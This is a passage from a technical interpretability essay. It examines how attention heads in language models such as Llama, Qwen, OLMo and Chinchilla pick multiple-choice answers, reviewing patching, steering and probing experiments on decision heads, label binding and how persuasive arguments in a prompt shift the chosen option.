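The most direct test of Sun and colleagues' account is to restore only a head's attention. In the persuaded run, they replaced the decision head's attention weights with those from the clean run and left the value vectors unchanged. If the head copies, moving its attention from Sydney back to Canberra should be enough to bring back C.

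| Head | Attention only | Whole output | Share recovered | Share recovered on the web-page task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | 42.10 | 47.28 | 89% | 99% |
| Gemma L29H11 | 56.87 | 65.72 | 87% | 83% |
| OLMo L18H19 | 27.05 | 36.42 | 74% | 101% |
| Qwen L24H29 | 19.93 | 28.36 | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen L24H31 | 28.16 | 36.10 | 78% | 102% |

The first two columns give the gain in the right answer's probability on the persuasion task, in percentage points. Attention accounts for most of persuasion's effect on these heads. Its shares on that task are a little higher when measured in logits, from 79 per cent for Qwen's L24H29 to 95 per cent for Llama.

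The remainder needs an explanation, especially in OLMo and Qwen. If the experiment had restored all the attention weights, the part of the clean output still missing would be

$$\sum_j \alpha^{\text{clean}}_{Tj}\, W_{OV}\left(r^{\text{clean}}_j - r^{\text{pers}}_j\right)$$

The argument would have changed the content of the positions the head reads, as well as how much the head attends to them. For example, the newline after Canberra might carry a weaker signal for "third option" in the persuaded run. That would be a small departure from pure copying, because some of the argument's effect would come through the value vectors.

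A less interesting possibility is that attention outside the list of options explains much of the gap. On the persuasion task, Sun and colleagues restored attention only within the list, so any change in attention to the rest of the prompt, including the argument, remained. On the web-page task they also restored attention to the documents, and the remainder nearly disappeared for every head except Gemma's. This result supports the explanation, although the tasks differ in other ways. Restoring attention to the whole prompt on the persuasion task would settle the question.

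Sun and colleagues ran a related experiment on the arguments without names. They restored the division of attention among the options but kept the total attention on the list at its persuaded level. This recovered 92 per cent of the whole-output effect in Llama and 80 per cent in OLMo. The lowest share they report, 59 per cent, comes from another OLMo head, L18H18, on questions where an added passage gives real evidence for a new answer. Attention may account for less of a head's effect when the change of answer is justified, but a result from one head on one task is only weak evidence for this.

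A single direction in the option tokens strongly influences how much the decision heads attend to each option. As a further control, Sun and colleagues added a large amount of this direction to one option's value vector while holding attention fixed. On the persuasion task, this changed the option's probability by 0.11 points or less, whereas the same addition to the keys changed it by tens of points. The direction therefore has almost no effect on the answer through the OV circuit. This is good evidence that the value vector does not encode "third option, well supported", at least if the model represents support along this direction.

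### Changing only what the head reads

The opposite experiment keeps attention fixed and changes the content at the attended position. If a head copies, its output should follow the new content. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran this experiment on sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary, where the right next word is the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John". Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this preference to between 12 and 22 attention heads in each model.

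These heads might have copied "John" from its first mention, or they might have detected that a name was repeated and raised that name's logit by some other route. To find out which, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. "John" still appeared twice in the original prompt, so a head that only detected repetition should still have raised the logit for "John".

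The heads' support moved instead to the substituted name. In the standard Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the changes were −0.36 and +0.42. The direction was the same in all four models tested.

This experiment tests the OV circuit much as attention patching tests the QK circuit, and together they test nearly the whole definition. But the models are small and only partly trained, and Dahiya and Blondin changed all the selected heads at once, so some of those heads may not copy. For decision heads, the evidence that output follows content comes mainly from the clusters and the alignment of averages, so a similar swap would be useful. If L17H24 is a copying head, it should produce an A when it attends to Canberra's newline but receives the value vector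 from Sydney's.

Dahiya and Blondin also give a reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence. They examined the five heads in each model that wrote most strongly towards the repeated name. Most behaved as copying heads should, attending to the name and mapping it towards its own logit through their OV circuit. But when they removed a direction that a linear classifier could use to tell that a name was repeated, the models' preference for the right name got worse, not better. A direction that looks meaningful to a researcher may not be the one the model depends on, so they base their claim of copying on the swap.

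### Writing something other than the attended token

Many methods for finding copying heads check whether the token a head attends to matches the token the model produces. Decision heads would fail this test, since they attend to a newline and the model outputs a letter. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) show that many other heads fail it too. They hid a sentence linking a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower in a long text and asked a question whose answer was "Yuki". A head can fail the test here by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and writing "Yuki".

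Their method, LOCOS, multiplies what a head writes from each position by the unembedding vector of the right answer, $u_y$:

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(\alpha_{Tj}\, W_{OV}\, r_j\right)$$

This is the position's direct contribution to the answer's logit. The head's score is its contribution from the hidden sentence minus its contribution from other text of equal length. In an illustration with two heads, one puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing useful, so its $\phi$ is near zero. The other puts only 0.08 there but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. LOCOS therefore selects the second head, whereas a ranking by attention would select the first.

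Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by disabling heads in Qwen3 8B and scoring how closely the model's answers matched the expected ones, from 0 to 1. Disabling the top 50 heads by LOCOS lowered the score from 0.40 to zero. Disabling the top 50 by token matching lowered it to 0.29, and disabling 50 random heads made little difference. To see how much of the advantage came from measuring what heads write, they repeated the ranking with attention weights in place of $\phi$. Disabling the top heads in that ranking lowered the score to 0.15. Across six models, $\phi$ worked better in three and about equally well in two. In Gemma 3 27B, ranking by attention worked better when 20 or more heads were disabled. Measuring what a head writes is therefore more reliable overall, but attention alone is still a fairly good guide to a head's importance.

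Whether these heads copy depends on where "Yuki" comes from. If the name appears earlier in the hidden sentence, previous layers can move it into the vectors at "Eiffel Tower", and the head then copies it from there. Token matching misses this because the contents of those vectors no longer match their tokens, as also happens at an option's newline. Gema and colleagues also give the example of a head that attends to "Paris" and writes "France". Here the OV circuit itself may convert the city into its country. Such a head does not compare items, but it does change the item it reads, so its operation is better described as a lookup than as copying. LOCOS gives both kinds of head a high score, so telling them apart requires checking what the source vectors already contain, as Sun and colleagues did when they found the four clusters already present in the option tokens.

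LOCOS is also limited for studying decision heads because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. This may be why its top heads tend to lie in late layers, although the pattern held in two checks that allow for indirect effects. Activation patching picked many of the same layers but few of the same heads, with only two of the top ten matching in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. A head in the middle of the model, such as L17H24, could have a large effect through later layers and still get a low LOCOS score.

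### When attention is split 60/40

The definition is easy to apply when a head attends to one option. Suppose instead that the head in the worked example gives 0.6 of its attention to Canberra and 0.4 to Sydney. Its output is

$$0.6\,(-1, 1, -1) + 0.4\,(1, 1, 1) = (-0.2,\ 1,\ -0.2)$$

This point lies on the edge of the tetrahedron between the two options, a little closer to Canberra. The logits are 1.4 for C, 0.6 for A and −1 for B and D, so the model gives C a probability of 61 per cent and A 28 per cent. The output contains both options' identities, each in proportion to the attention that option received. The OV circuit has still only copied, because if Sydney had received no attention, the vector written for Canberra would have had the same direction and only a different length.

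But the proportions themselves could result from weighing evidence. Suppose one sentence in the prompt adds 1.0 to Canberra's attention score and another adds 0.6 to Sydney's. Canberra's lead of 0.4 gives weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. If a third sentence adds another 0.6 to Sydney's score, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.55 and the answer changes to A. The head's output then reflects all three pieces of evidence according to their strength, so it would be misleading to call the head a mere copier. Its OV circuit copies, but its attention does some weighing. The same 60/40 split, and therefore the same output, could also arise without any weighing of evidence, because the query is vague or the two lines look alike. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and check whether the attention scores change with it.

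Even at its best, this kind of weighing is crude. Attention weights sum to one, so they reflect how the options compare, not how well supported each one is. Scores of 5.4 and 5.0 give the same split as 0.4 and 0. However, real heads can send spare attention to an unimportant token, such as the first one in the text, which weakens the signal when every option scores poorly. A mixture also cannot favour an option that the head does not attend to. If a fact on Sydney's line and a fact on Canberra's line together implied that the answer was Perth, no blend of their two vectors would raise D above B. Another part of the model would first have to derive that answer from the two facts.

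Even splits seem to be uncommon in Llama, at least in the prompts that Sun and colleagues kept. They required the chosen option to lead by 10 points, and the 60/40 split above gives a lead of 34, so similar cases would have passed the filter. If there were many, the outputs would spread along the edges of the tetrahedron, but they gather near its corners. OLMo's head is less clear-cut on the web-page task, where the index for its output is 1.783.

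Sun and colleagues take the jump from one corner to another as a sign that persuasion does not work by gradually increasing uncertainty. That is a fair description of the head's output, but it need not be true of the attention scores before the softmax. With two options, a lead of 3 in the scores gives the leader 95 per cent of the attention. If an argument slowly moved Canberra from 3 points ahead to 3 points behind, the weights would swing from 95/5 to 5/95, and most of the change would happen when the scores were nearly level. Comparing only the start and the end would show a sudden jump, even if the argument had shifted the scores gradually.

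## Heads that read labels and heads that read option text

To answer the Australian question, a model has to choose Canberra and find the letter that labels it. Researchers call this second step symbol binding. A head that only finds letters would copy the letter even in a model that had reasoned carefully about the options. So what Sun and colleagues' result implies about reasoning depends on which of these two jobs their decision heads do.

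Choosing the right letter and choosing the right option text are separate tasks, and a model can fail at one while managing the other. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, scoring each model by the letter it ranked highest and by the option text it ranked highest. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by option text |
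|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did a little better than chance on the option texts but no better than chance on the letters. The two smaller models again scored at chance on a test that required no facts, only finding the option that matched a given word fragment. They spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had the format right but could not connect a letter to its text.

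In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a clearer gap with a test called Colors. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours. Every model they tested could produce the word "yellow", but some could not produce the letter for that option. One version of OLMo 7B went from near chance to near perfect on Colors between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while it still did poorly on harder multiple-choice tests.

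### Correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues searched Chinchilla 70B for the components that write the correct letter directly to the output, using six MMLU topics on which the model did well. Out of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. When the researchers inserted the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

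The heads fell into four rough groups. Correct letter heads attend from the final token to the correct option's letter and raise its logit. One of them, L40H62, had the largest direct effect of any component. Single letter heads nearly always attend to the same letter, and uniform heads attend to all four letters about equally. Amplification heads, in late layers, attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and probably strengthen information that is already there.

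Because of the causal mask, the vector at the label "C" cannot contain anything about Canberra, which comes after it. But it can reflect the options before it, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that a head could use this. The head would give no attention to labels that come after the right answer's text, and among the remaining labels it would attend more to those with more wrong answers before them. If C is right, D is excluded, and A, B and C have zero, one and two wrong answers before them, so the keys alone would be enough for C to get the most attention.

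To see whether correct letter heads do this, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a deviation from that average:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k + \delta q \cdot \delta k$$

Only the fourth term singled out the right label, so the query must change with the answer. A fixed query would be enough if the labels themselves encoded which option was right, but then the third term would have been largest at the right label. The last token therefore already encodes the choice when a correct letter head acts, and the head looks up the letter.

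This lookup uses only a small part of the head's capacity. Three directions accounted for 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in queries and keys, and attention computed from those three alone worked as well as the full version. The keys formed a tetrahedron with one corner for each label, and the queries for each answer pointed roughly towards the matching corner. Sun and colleagues stress that this tetrahedron is different from theirs. The corners in Chinchilla represent labels for a query to match, while those in Llama represent the signals that a decision head writes.

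Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the three directions stood for "first item", "second item" and so on, so they changed the prompts to check. Using different separators between options made little difference. When they replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the log-probability of the right letter. The queries and keys still pointed roughly the same way but were shorter. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, and the correct letter heads barely attended to the numbers. The directions therefore seem to represent partly an item's place in a list and partly the familiar letters.

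One unexplained result is that, on questions where B was right, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, even though their direct effects were positive on average.

### Content gatherers

If the last token already encodes the choice when L40H62 acts, some earlier component must have put it there. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find that component. This method replaces a component's output only where one chosen later component reads it. They replaced outputs that feed the queries of the correct letter heads and measured how much attention moved to the correct letter.

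L24H18 had the strongest and most consistent effect. Its total effect on the answer is large, but its direct effect is small. Like L19H51 and L26H20, it attends from the final token to the last tokens of the correct option's text. Lieberum and colleagues named these heads content gatherers. The gatherers sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer.

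Chinchilla thus seems to answer in two steps. A content gatherer brings information from the right option's text to the last token, and a correct letter head uses that information to find the label. Meanwhile, many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthen each letter's identity at its label, whether or not that option is right. This account is preliminary, and it leaves open how a gatherer finds the right text. Lieberum and colleagues guess that the gatherer's query contains a compressed form of the question, which the head matches against each option's text. If so, the gatherers' QK circuits would help choose the answer.

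Sun and colleagues place their decision heads closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads because decision heads attend to the end of an option's text rather than its label. Correct letter heads only copy, so one would not expect to find reasoning in them. Decision heads attend to positions where earlier layers could have assessed the options, so the finding that they copy is more informative.

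The resemblance may not go beyond attention, though. L24H18 works mostly through the correct letter heads. L17H24 is Llama's decision head, but its restoration score doesn't show whether Llama needs a separate letter lookup afterwards.

### Position first, symbol later

Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of the same two steps in newer models. They took questions that a model answered correctly, moved the right answer to another place in the list and swapped the output of one layer at a time between the two versions. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, swapping the output of layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, though layers 22 and 23 contributed slightly.

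To see at which layer the letter itself appeared, they multiplied each layer's output by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. The correct letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably raised any letter's logit. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters together, so the difference between the letters came from the attention heads.

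Unusual symbols showed the two steps more clearly. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo's middle layers favoured one of A to D, although none of those was a label in the prompt. The model switched to the right symbol only at layer 29, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23. This is consistent with each model first choosing a position in the list, then using the usual letter for that position until later layers corrected it.

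Wiegreffe and colleagues also swapped activations between a prompt with the labels A to D and one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the right answer in the same place. With only the symbol changed, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. The evidence for this split comes mainly from OLMo. The detour through A to D did not occur with the labels 1 to 4, so it is not universal.

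*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides a direct test of such an account. The researcher writes a small program that is supposed to match the model's computation, with a variable for something such as the position of the right option. They then set that variable to its value on a second question and make the corresponding change inside the model. Suppose the right option in the second question is third and has the label R. If the changed part of the model holds a position, the model should now output the label of the third option in its own prompt. If it holds a label, the model should output R. According to Wong and colleagues, the benchmark's results favour an account in which the model first computes the position of the right option and then looks up its label.

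### A winner without a letter

Wong and colleagues' classifiers could predict the model's choice from the newline after the last option. The training prompts always lettered the options in order, so a classifier that predicted "C" could have been detecting either the letter or the third position. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place and tested the classifiers without retraining them.

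At the newline after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the winning option's position from the middle layers, but they could not identify its new letter from any layer. In late layers at the end of the prompt, they identified the new letter almost perfectly but could no longer identify the position. The results were similar in both models tested, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. This is good evidence that the models represent a winner before they represent its letter.

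It is less clear whether the models use this early winner. Wong and colleagues took prompts with different answers and swapped the part of the residual stream that the classifiers read. Swapping it at the newline after the last option had almost no effect on the letter the model gave. The effect was large only at the final token. The early signal could be a by-product that no later component needs.

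A simpler signal on the individual options did affect the answer. Wong and colleagues trained another classifier to predict, from the newline after each option, whether the model would choose that option. They trained it on school science questions, but it also picked the right option every time on a version of the Colors test, in the middle and late layers of both models. They then swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. At the newlines of these two options, they restored the classifier's signal for each letter to its original value, so the wrong option now had both the right answer's original letter and the signal of a right option. This brought that letter's logit 87 per cent of the way back to its level in the original prompt in Llama, and 45 per cent of the way in Qwen.

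Together, these experiments are consistent with earlier layers rating each option on its own line and a decision head making only the final comparison, through its attention. The evidence is limited because one intervention changed a single direction and the other changed several, and Wong and colleagues warn against comparing the success of the two interventions too closely.

Sun and colleagues' prompts could not settle whether a newline marks "third option" or "C", but another experiment by Wong and colleagues helps. They swapped two options' letters, then replaced the whole vectors at the newlines after those options with the vectors from the original prompt. The option texts and their positions had not changed, so only the letters could make the old and new vectors differ. The original letter's logit recovered fully in Llama and by 76 per cent in Qwen. The newline must therefore carry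 the letter, though it may also carry the position. If the same is true in Llama 3 8B, L17H24 could pass on the letter in the same step as the choice, without the separate lookup that Chinchilla seems to use.

### Reading the choice from a single head

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, showed that some heads' queries and keys can be a better guide to the right answer than the model's output. For each option $i$, they take the query at the last token $T$ and the key at the newline $n_i$ after the option's text, and compute the query-key score:

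$$S_i = q_T \cdot k_{n_i}$$

They do this before the model rotates the vectors by position. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. To choose a head, they measure every head's accuracy on 5 per cent of the questions, then test the best one on the rest. They call heads that identify the right option in this way select-and-copy heads.

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the model and its best head when the prompt contains no solved examples. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue consists of questions about dialogues.

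| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 → 61.0 | 54.9 → 70.6 | 33.5 → 60.9 | 46.6 → 52.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.3 → 74.5 | 82.0 → 87.6 | 82.5 → 82.1 | 44.3 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 → 62.5 | 80.7 → 84.2 | 39.2 → 64.0 | 51.5 → 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 → 75.9 | 88.9 → 91.3 | 69.5 → 85.2 | 18.9 → 68.7 |

A head's advantage over the model's own answers is largest where those answers are poor. Each HaluDialogue question had four real options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right. Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than it would have by guessing among the four real options, yet one of its heads ranked the right option first in more than two thirds of the questions. Much of the information needed to answer was evidently present in the model but didn't lead it to output the right letter. On MMLU and HellaSwag,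 Llama 3 70B did slightly better than its best head.

The comparison slightly favours the head, because Tulchinskii and colleagues used known answers to select it, while the model's output had no similar advantage. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in some cases, as did correcting the output for the model's preference for particular letters. With both changes, Llama 3.1 8B's own output was sometimes marginally better than the head. Much of the head's advantage therefore seems to come from avoiding problems with the answer format.

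In Llama 3.1 8B, the most reliable heads are in layers 12 to 21, and four of them beat the model's output on all four tests. Two of these, L17H26 and L17H29, are in the same layer as the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and they also attend strongly to the newline after the correct option. Setting the outputs of all the select-and-copy heads to zero reduced accuracy almost to chance.

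These heads are therefore necessary, but Wong and colleagues' experiments suggest that they may only be finding a mark that earlier layers have left on the correct option's newline.

### When the format changes the answer

If a model chose an option and then bound it to a letter without error, changing the labels would not affect its accuracy. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, tested this by changing only the labels and leaving the questions and option texts alone. These are their results, in per cent, on reading-comprehension questions from school exams:

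| Model | A, B, C, D | i, ii, iii, iv | 1, 2, 3, 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

Mistral 7B scored almost 26 points lower with Roman numerals as labels, although the passages were the same. Among the Llama 2 models, the differences were smaller in the larger models but did not disappear.

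Yang and colleagues looked for the source of this option-symbol bias in Llama 2 7B using path patching, swapping each head's output between prompts with different labels. Nearly all the heads with the largest effects were between layers 15 and 25. The top two attended almost entirely to the labels, while two heads with much smaller effects spread their attention over the question and the option texts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on the symbols, selecting one that fits as the next token instead of using what the options mean.

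The experiment does not establish this conclusion. The paired prompts differed only in their labels, so patching could detect only heads that respond to labels. The top head also gave most of its attention to the label the model then output, as a correct letter head would. A model that chose by meaning but lost accuracy when looking up an unfamiliar symbol could produce the same results.

Switching these heads off had mixed effects. When Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the top 32 to zero, accuracy on MMLU fell from 36.5 to 34.5 per cent with the labels A to D but rose from 25.5 to 32.5 per cent with Roman numerals. They got better results with a gentler intervention, which pushed each head's output further from its average over many questions and label sets, with a stronger push for heads with larger effects. This raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of test and label set, and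 by 10 points for Roman numerals on MMLU. A constant preference for certain symbols had apparently been hiding some of the information about the right answer.

Models that take images as well as text have similar problems. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested 48 combinations of labels and punctuation. The accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OV, differed by nearly 50 points between two of them. Some of the largest drops came when the tokeniser merged a label with its punctuation. For instance, it might split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", leaving no separate "A" token in the prompt for a head to copy.

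Labels also mattered when Rosenthal and colleagues kept the punctuation fixed. They identified a set of copying heads that attend to labels and measured how much more attention each head gave its top label than the second. Accuracy was higher with label sets that had larger gaps, with a correlation of about 0.93 on each of two tests. Each correlation rests on only four or five label sets and does not show that the attention gap causes the higher accuracy. They also gave each model its own free-form answer before asking it to pick an option. Accuracy still varied with the format, so at least part of the problem arises after the model has put an answer into words.

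## What decides where the head looks

When an argument for Sydney shifts a decision head's attention away from Canberra, the head's attention scores must have changed. Each score depends on the query at the last token and the key at the option, and Sun and colleagues argue that the change comes mainly from the keys. In their account, heads in earlier layers use the argument to adjust a single number on each option's line, and the decision head attends most to the option with the highest number. The earlier heads would therefore rate the options, and the decision head's softmax would only have to compare the ratings.

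### One number for each option

Write $M$ for the head's QK circuit, scaled so that the score of option $j$ is $r_T^\top M r_j$, where $r_T$ is the residual stream at the last token and $r_j$ the residual stream at the option. $M$ has thousands of rows and columns, and it governs many kinds of attention besides the choice between options. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for one direction $u_q$ in the last token's vector and one direction $u_k$ in the vectors it attends to that would reproduce the scores as closely as possible on their own. Replacing $M$ with $u_q u_q^\top M u_k u_k^\top$, a rank-one approximation, splits the score into three factors:

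$$\hat s_j = (u_q \cdot r_T)\,(u_q^\top M u_k)\,(u_k \cdot r_j)$$

The query term $u_q \cdot r_T$ depends only on the last token, so it is the same for all four options. The coupling $u_q^\top M u_k$ is a constant set by the head's weights. Only the key term $u_k \cdot r_j$ differs between options, and this is the routing feature. With $b_j$ for the key term and $g$ for the product of the other two factors, the ratio of the attention on two options is

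$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_i} = e^{\,g\,(b_j - b_i)}$$

As long as $g$ is positive, the option with the largest $b_j$ gets the most attention, whatever the query. A larger $g$ only increases that option's share.

Suppose the key terms for Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth are 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0.2. Canberra gets 54 per cent of the attention on the four options when $g = 1$, and 79 per cent when $g = 2$. If an argument raises Sydney's key term to 1.7, Sydney leads at either value of $g$. Only a negative $g$ could reverse the order. Sun and colleagues required the query term to be positive on the prompts they used to find the directions, and it was also positive on every prompt they held back for testing.

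They chose the directions to match the head's scores at every token it could attend to, without using the answers. On the persuasion task's test prompts, the approximation and the real head shared 75 to 80 per cent of their three most attended tokens. The approximation's top-ranked token received, on average, between 0.2 and 6.8 percentage points less attention than the token the real head attended to most. The overlap was lowest, at 64 per cent, for one of Qwen's two heads on the web-page task.

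This is a close fit for such a simple formula, but it leaves some doubt. The measures cover all the tokens in the prompt, so they don't show how often the approximation picks the same option as the head. The formula also reduces the query to a single number, which can't specify "the third option" or "the capital of Australia". If the query did specify an option, the only sign of it in the approximation would be a poor fit.

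### Steering the choice

To test whether the routing feature controls the answer, Sun and colleagues removed it from every key the decision head could read and then added a chosen amount to the key at one option's final newline. They measured the amount in standard deviations of the feature across option newlines in the training prompts. On each prompt they targeted all four options in turn, so an intervention with no influence on the choice would hit its target exactly 25 per cent of the time. At 8 standard deviations, the model chose the targeted option far more often:

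| Model | Persuasion task | Web-page task | Average gain in the option's probability, persuasion task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 67% | 29 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 61% | 51 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 88% | 69% | 51 points |
| Qwen3 4B, both heads | 90% | 72% | 64 points |

The same experiment with random directions gave rates between 24.5 and 25.1 per cent, and the value-vector control mentioned earlier left the rate at 25 per cent. These controls rule out general disruption as the explanation. They are weaker evidence that this direction is special, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever the query responds to.

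The test also uses a very large push of 8 standard deviations, which is probably well outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Adding a direction that the query responds to positively is almost bound to raise attention. Even so, Llama missed the targeted option 44 per cent of the time, so other components can outweigh its decision head. The results show that the feature can redirect the answer, but not how much of persuasion it explains. A researcher could test that by restoring only the feature's clean values in a persuaded run.

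Wong and colleagues ran a similar test in two other models, using the direction along which their classifier detected the option the model would choose. They swapped the texts of the right option and a wrong one, then restored only the classifier's original signal for each letter at the newlines after those two options. This brought the original letter's logit 75 per cent of the way back in Llama 3.2 3B and 38 per cent in Qwen3 8B. Restoring the whole vectors recovered only 18 per cent in Llama but 91 per cent in Qwen. Restoring a single number at each option thus had a large effect in Llama, while in Qwen a large effect required much more of the vector. They suggest that the signal could be a local routing feature that later attention uses, but they did not trace which heads read it.

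### The heads that write the feature

The routing feature is in the option tokens' vectors in the middle of the model, so earlier layers must have put it there. To find those layers, Sun and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that differed in little except whether the argument worked. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, replace every mention of the option argued for with a generic phrase. "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", while Columbus's name stayed in the list of options. They kept only the versions for which the model still answered correctly. For the patching experiments, they used the 868 cases, across the four models, in which the original argument had clearly changed the answer, so in every pair the argument worked only when it named the option.

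They then copied the output of one attention layer at a time from one run of a pair to the other, at the option tokens only. For a few layers in the middle of each model, this changed the answer substantially and also changed the difference in the routing feature between the right option and the one argued for. The effects were strongest several layers before the decision heads and much weaker in the layers just before those heads.

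A comparison of weights gave a matching pattern. For each earlier head, Sun and colleagues estimated how its output changes on the way to the decision layer, using a linear approximation averaged over Wikipedia text. With $B$ for the head's OV circuit followed by this approximation, they computed

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert u_k^\top B \rVert}{\lVert B \rVert_F}$$

The square of this score is the fraction of the head's transported output, measured by squared size, that lies along the routing direction. Scores were generally higher in the earlier layers, where patching had the largest effects, than in the layers immediately before the decision heads. This agreement is helpful but secondary evidence, because the score measures what a head's weights could write, not what it writes on a given prompt.

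Next, Sun and colleagues searched for individual heads that both read the argument and affect the answer. A head qualified if the option tokens gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the argument through it, and if patching it alone moved the right answer's probability by at least one point. They then selected eight heads in each model and patched them all at once:

| Model | Fall in the right answer after copying from the named to the anonymised run | Share of the gap | Rise after copying from the anonymised to the named run | Share of the gap |
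|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60 points | 72% | 38 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 points | 12% | 60 points | 63% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 34 points | 66% | 28 points | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32 points | 32% | 26 points | 26% |

The gap is the difference in the right answer's probability between the two runs. In Llama, eight heads can transfer most of the argument's effect to a prompt where the argument had failed, but removing their contribution eliminates less than half of that effect, probably because other heads act as backups. Gemma's eight heads can transfer little of the effect by themselves, but the argument loses most of its effect without their usual output. In Qwen, much of the effect must pass through other parts of the model.

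Sun and colleagues describe these heads as reading persuasive keywords, which is only partly accurate. At the tokens of the targeted option's text, the heads gave 40 per cent of their attention to the argument. Of that attention, 29 per cent went to the option's name, which makes up only 5.5 per cent of the argument's tokens, but 53 per cent went to other words. The newline after an option, where the decision heads mostly attend, gave 22 per cent of its attention to the argument, and more of that went to punctuation than to the name. Punctuation may carry a summary of the words before it, so attention alone cannot show what these heads take from the argument. The joint patches also moved each head's entire output, including any information from outside the argument.

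### Testing the link to the decision heads

Earlier heads could change the answer without involving the decision heads. Two experiments tested this by separating changes in the earlier layers from the changes in attention they cause.

In the replay experiment, Sun and colleagues patched an earlier layer, recorded the decision heads' new attention weights, and imposed those weights on a fresh run without the patch. If the earlier layer acts through the decision heads' attention, the answer should change in the same way in the fresh run. In the freeze experiment, they applied the patch but held the decision heads' attention at its pre-patch values, which should block the change.

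Replaying the attention reproduced much of the effect, and freezing it removed much of it. Including a few other heads from the same part of the model usually strengthened both results. In Llama, these included L17H26, the counterpart of one of the select-and-copy heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Together, the experiments give good causal evidence that the option tokens affect the answer through the decision heads' attention. They must also affect it in other ways, because freezing the attention left some of the effect.

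### Arguments that never name their answer

Token matching, a much simpler process, could explain this path. If the argument mentions Sydney several times, the "Sydney" in option A can be matched to those earlier mentions, much as an induction head matches repeated tokens. Option A would then receive a higher routing feature just because its name had appeared before, regardless of the argument's content.

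Sun and colleagues tested this with the arguments that replace names with descriptions. These still switched many answers, but switches to the option argued for fell by 28 per cent in Llama, about 45 per cent in Gemma and OLMo, and 60 per cent in Qwen. Names therefore help a great deal, especially in Qwen, but matching them is not the whole explanation, since the model can connect "the Father of History" to Herodotus only if it knows whom the phrase describes.

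The test doesn't rule out a looser kind of matching, in which any passage about an option boosts that option, even if the passage doesn't name it. Passages that describe Herodotus without recommending him, or that argue against him, would help settle this. If they raised his routing feature as much as the original arguments do, the feature would be tracking whether a passage is about him, not whether it supports him. Sun and colleagues also looked only for the decision heads in these prompts, so it is unclear whether the earlier heads that read names also read descriptions.

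### Correcting the keys

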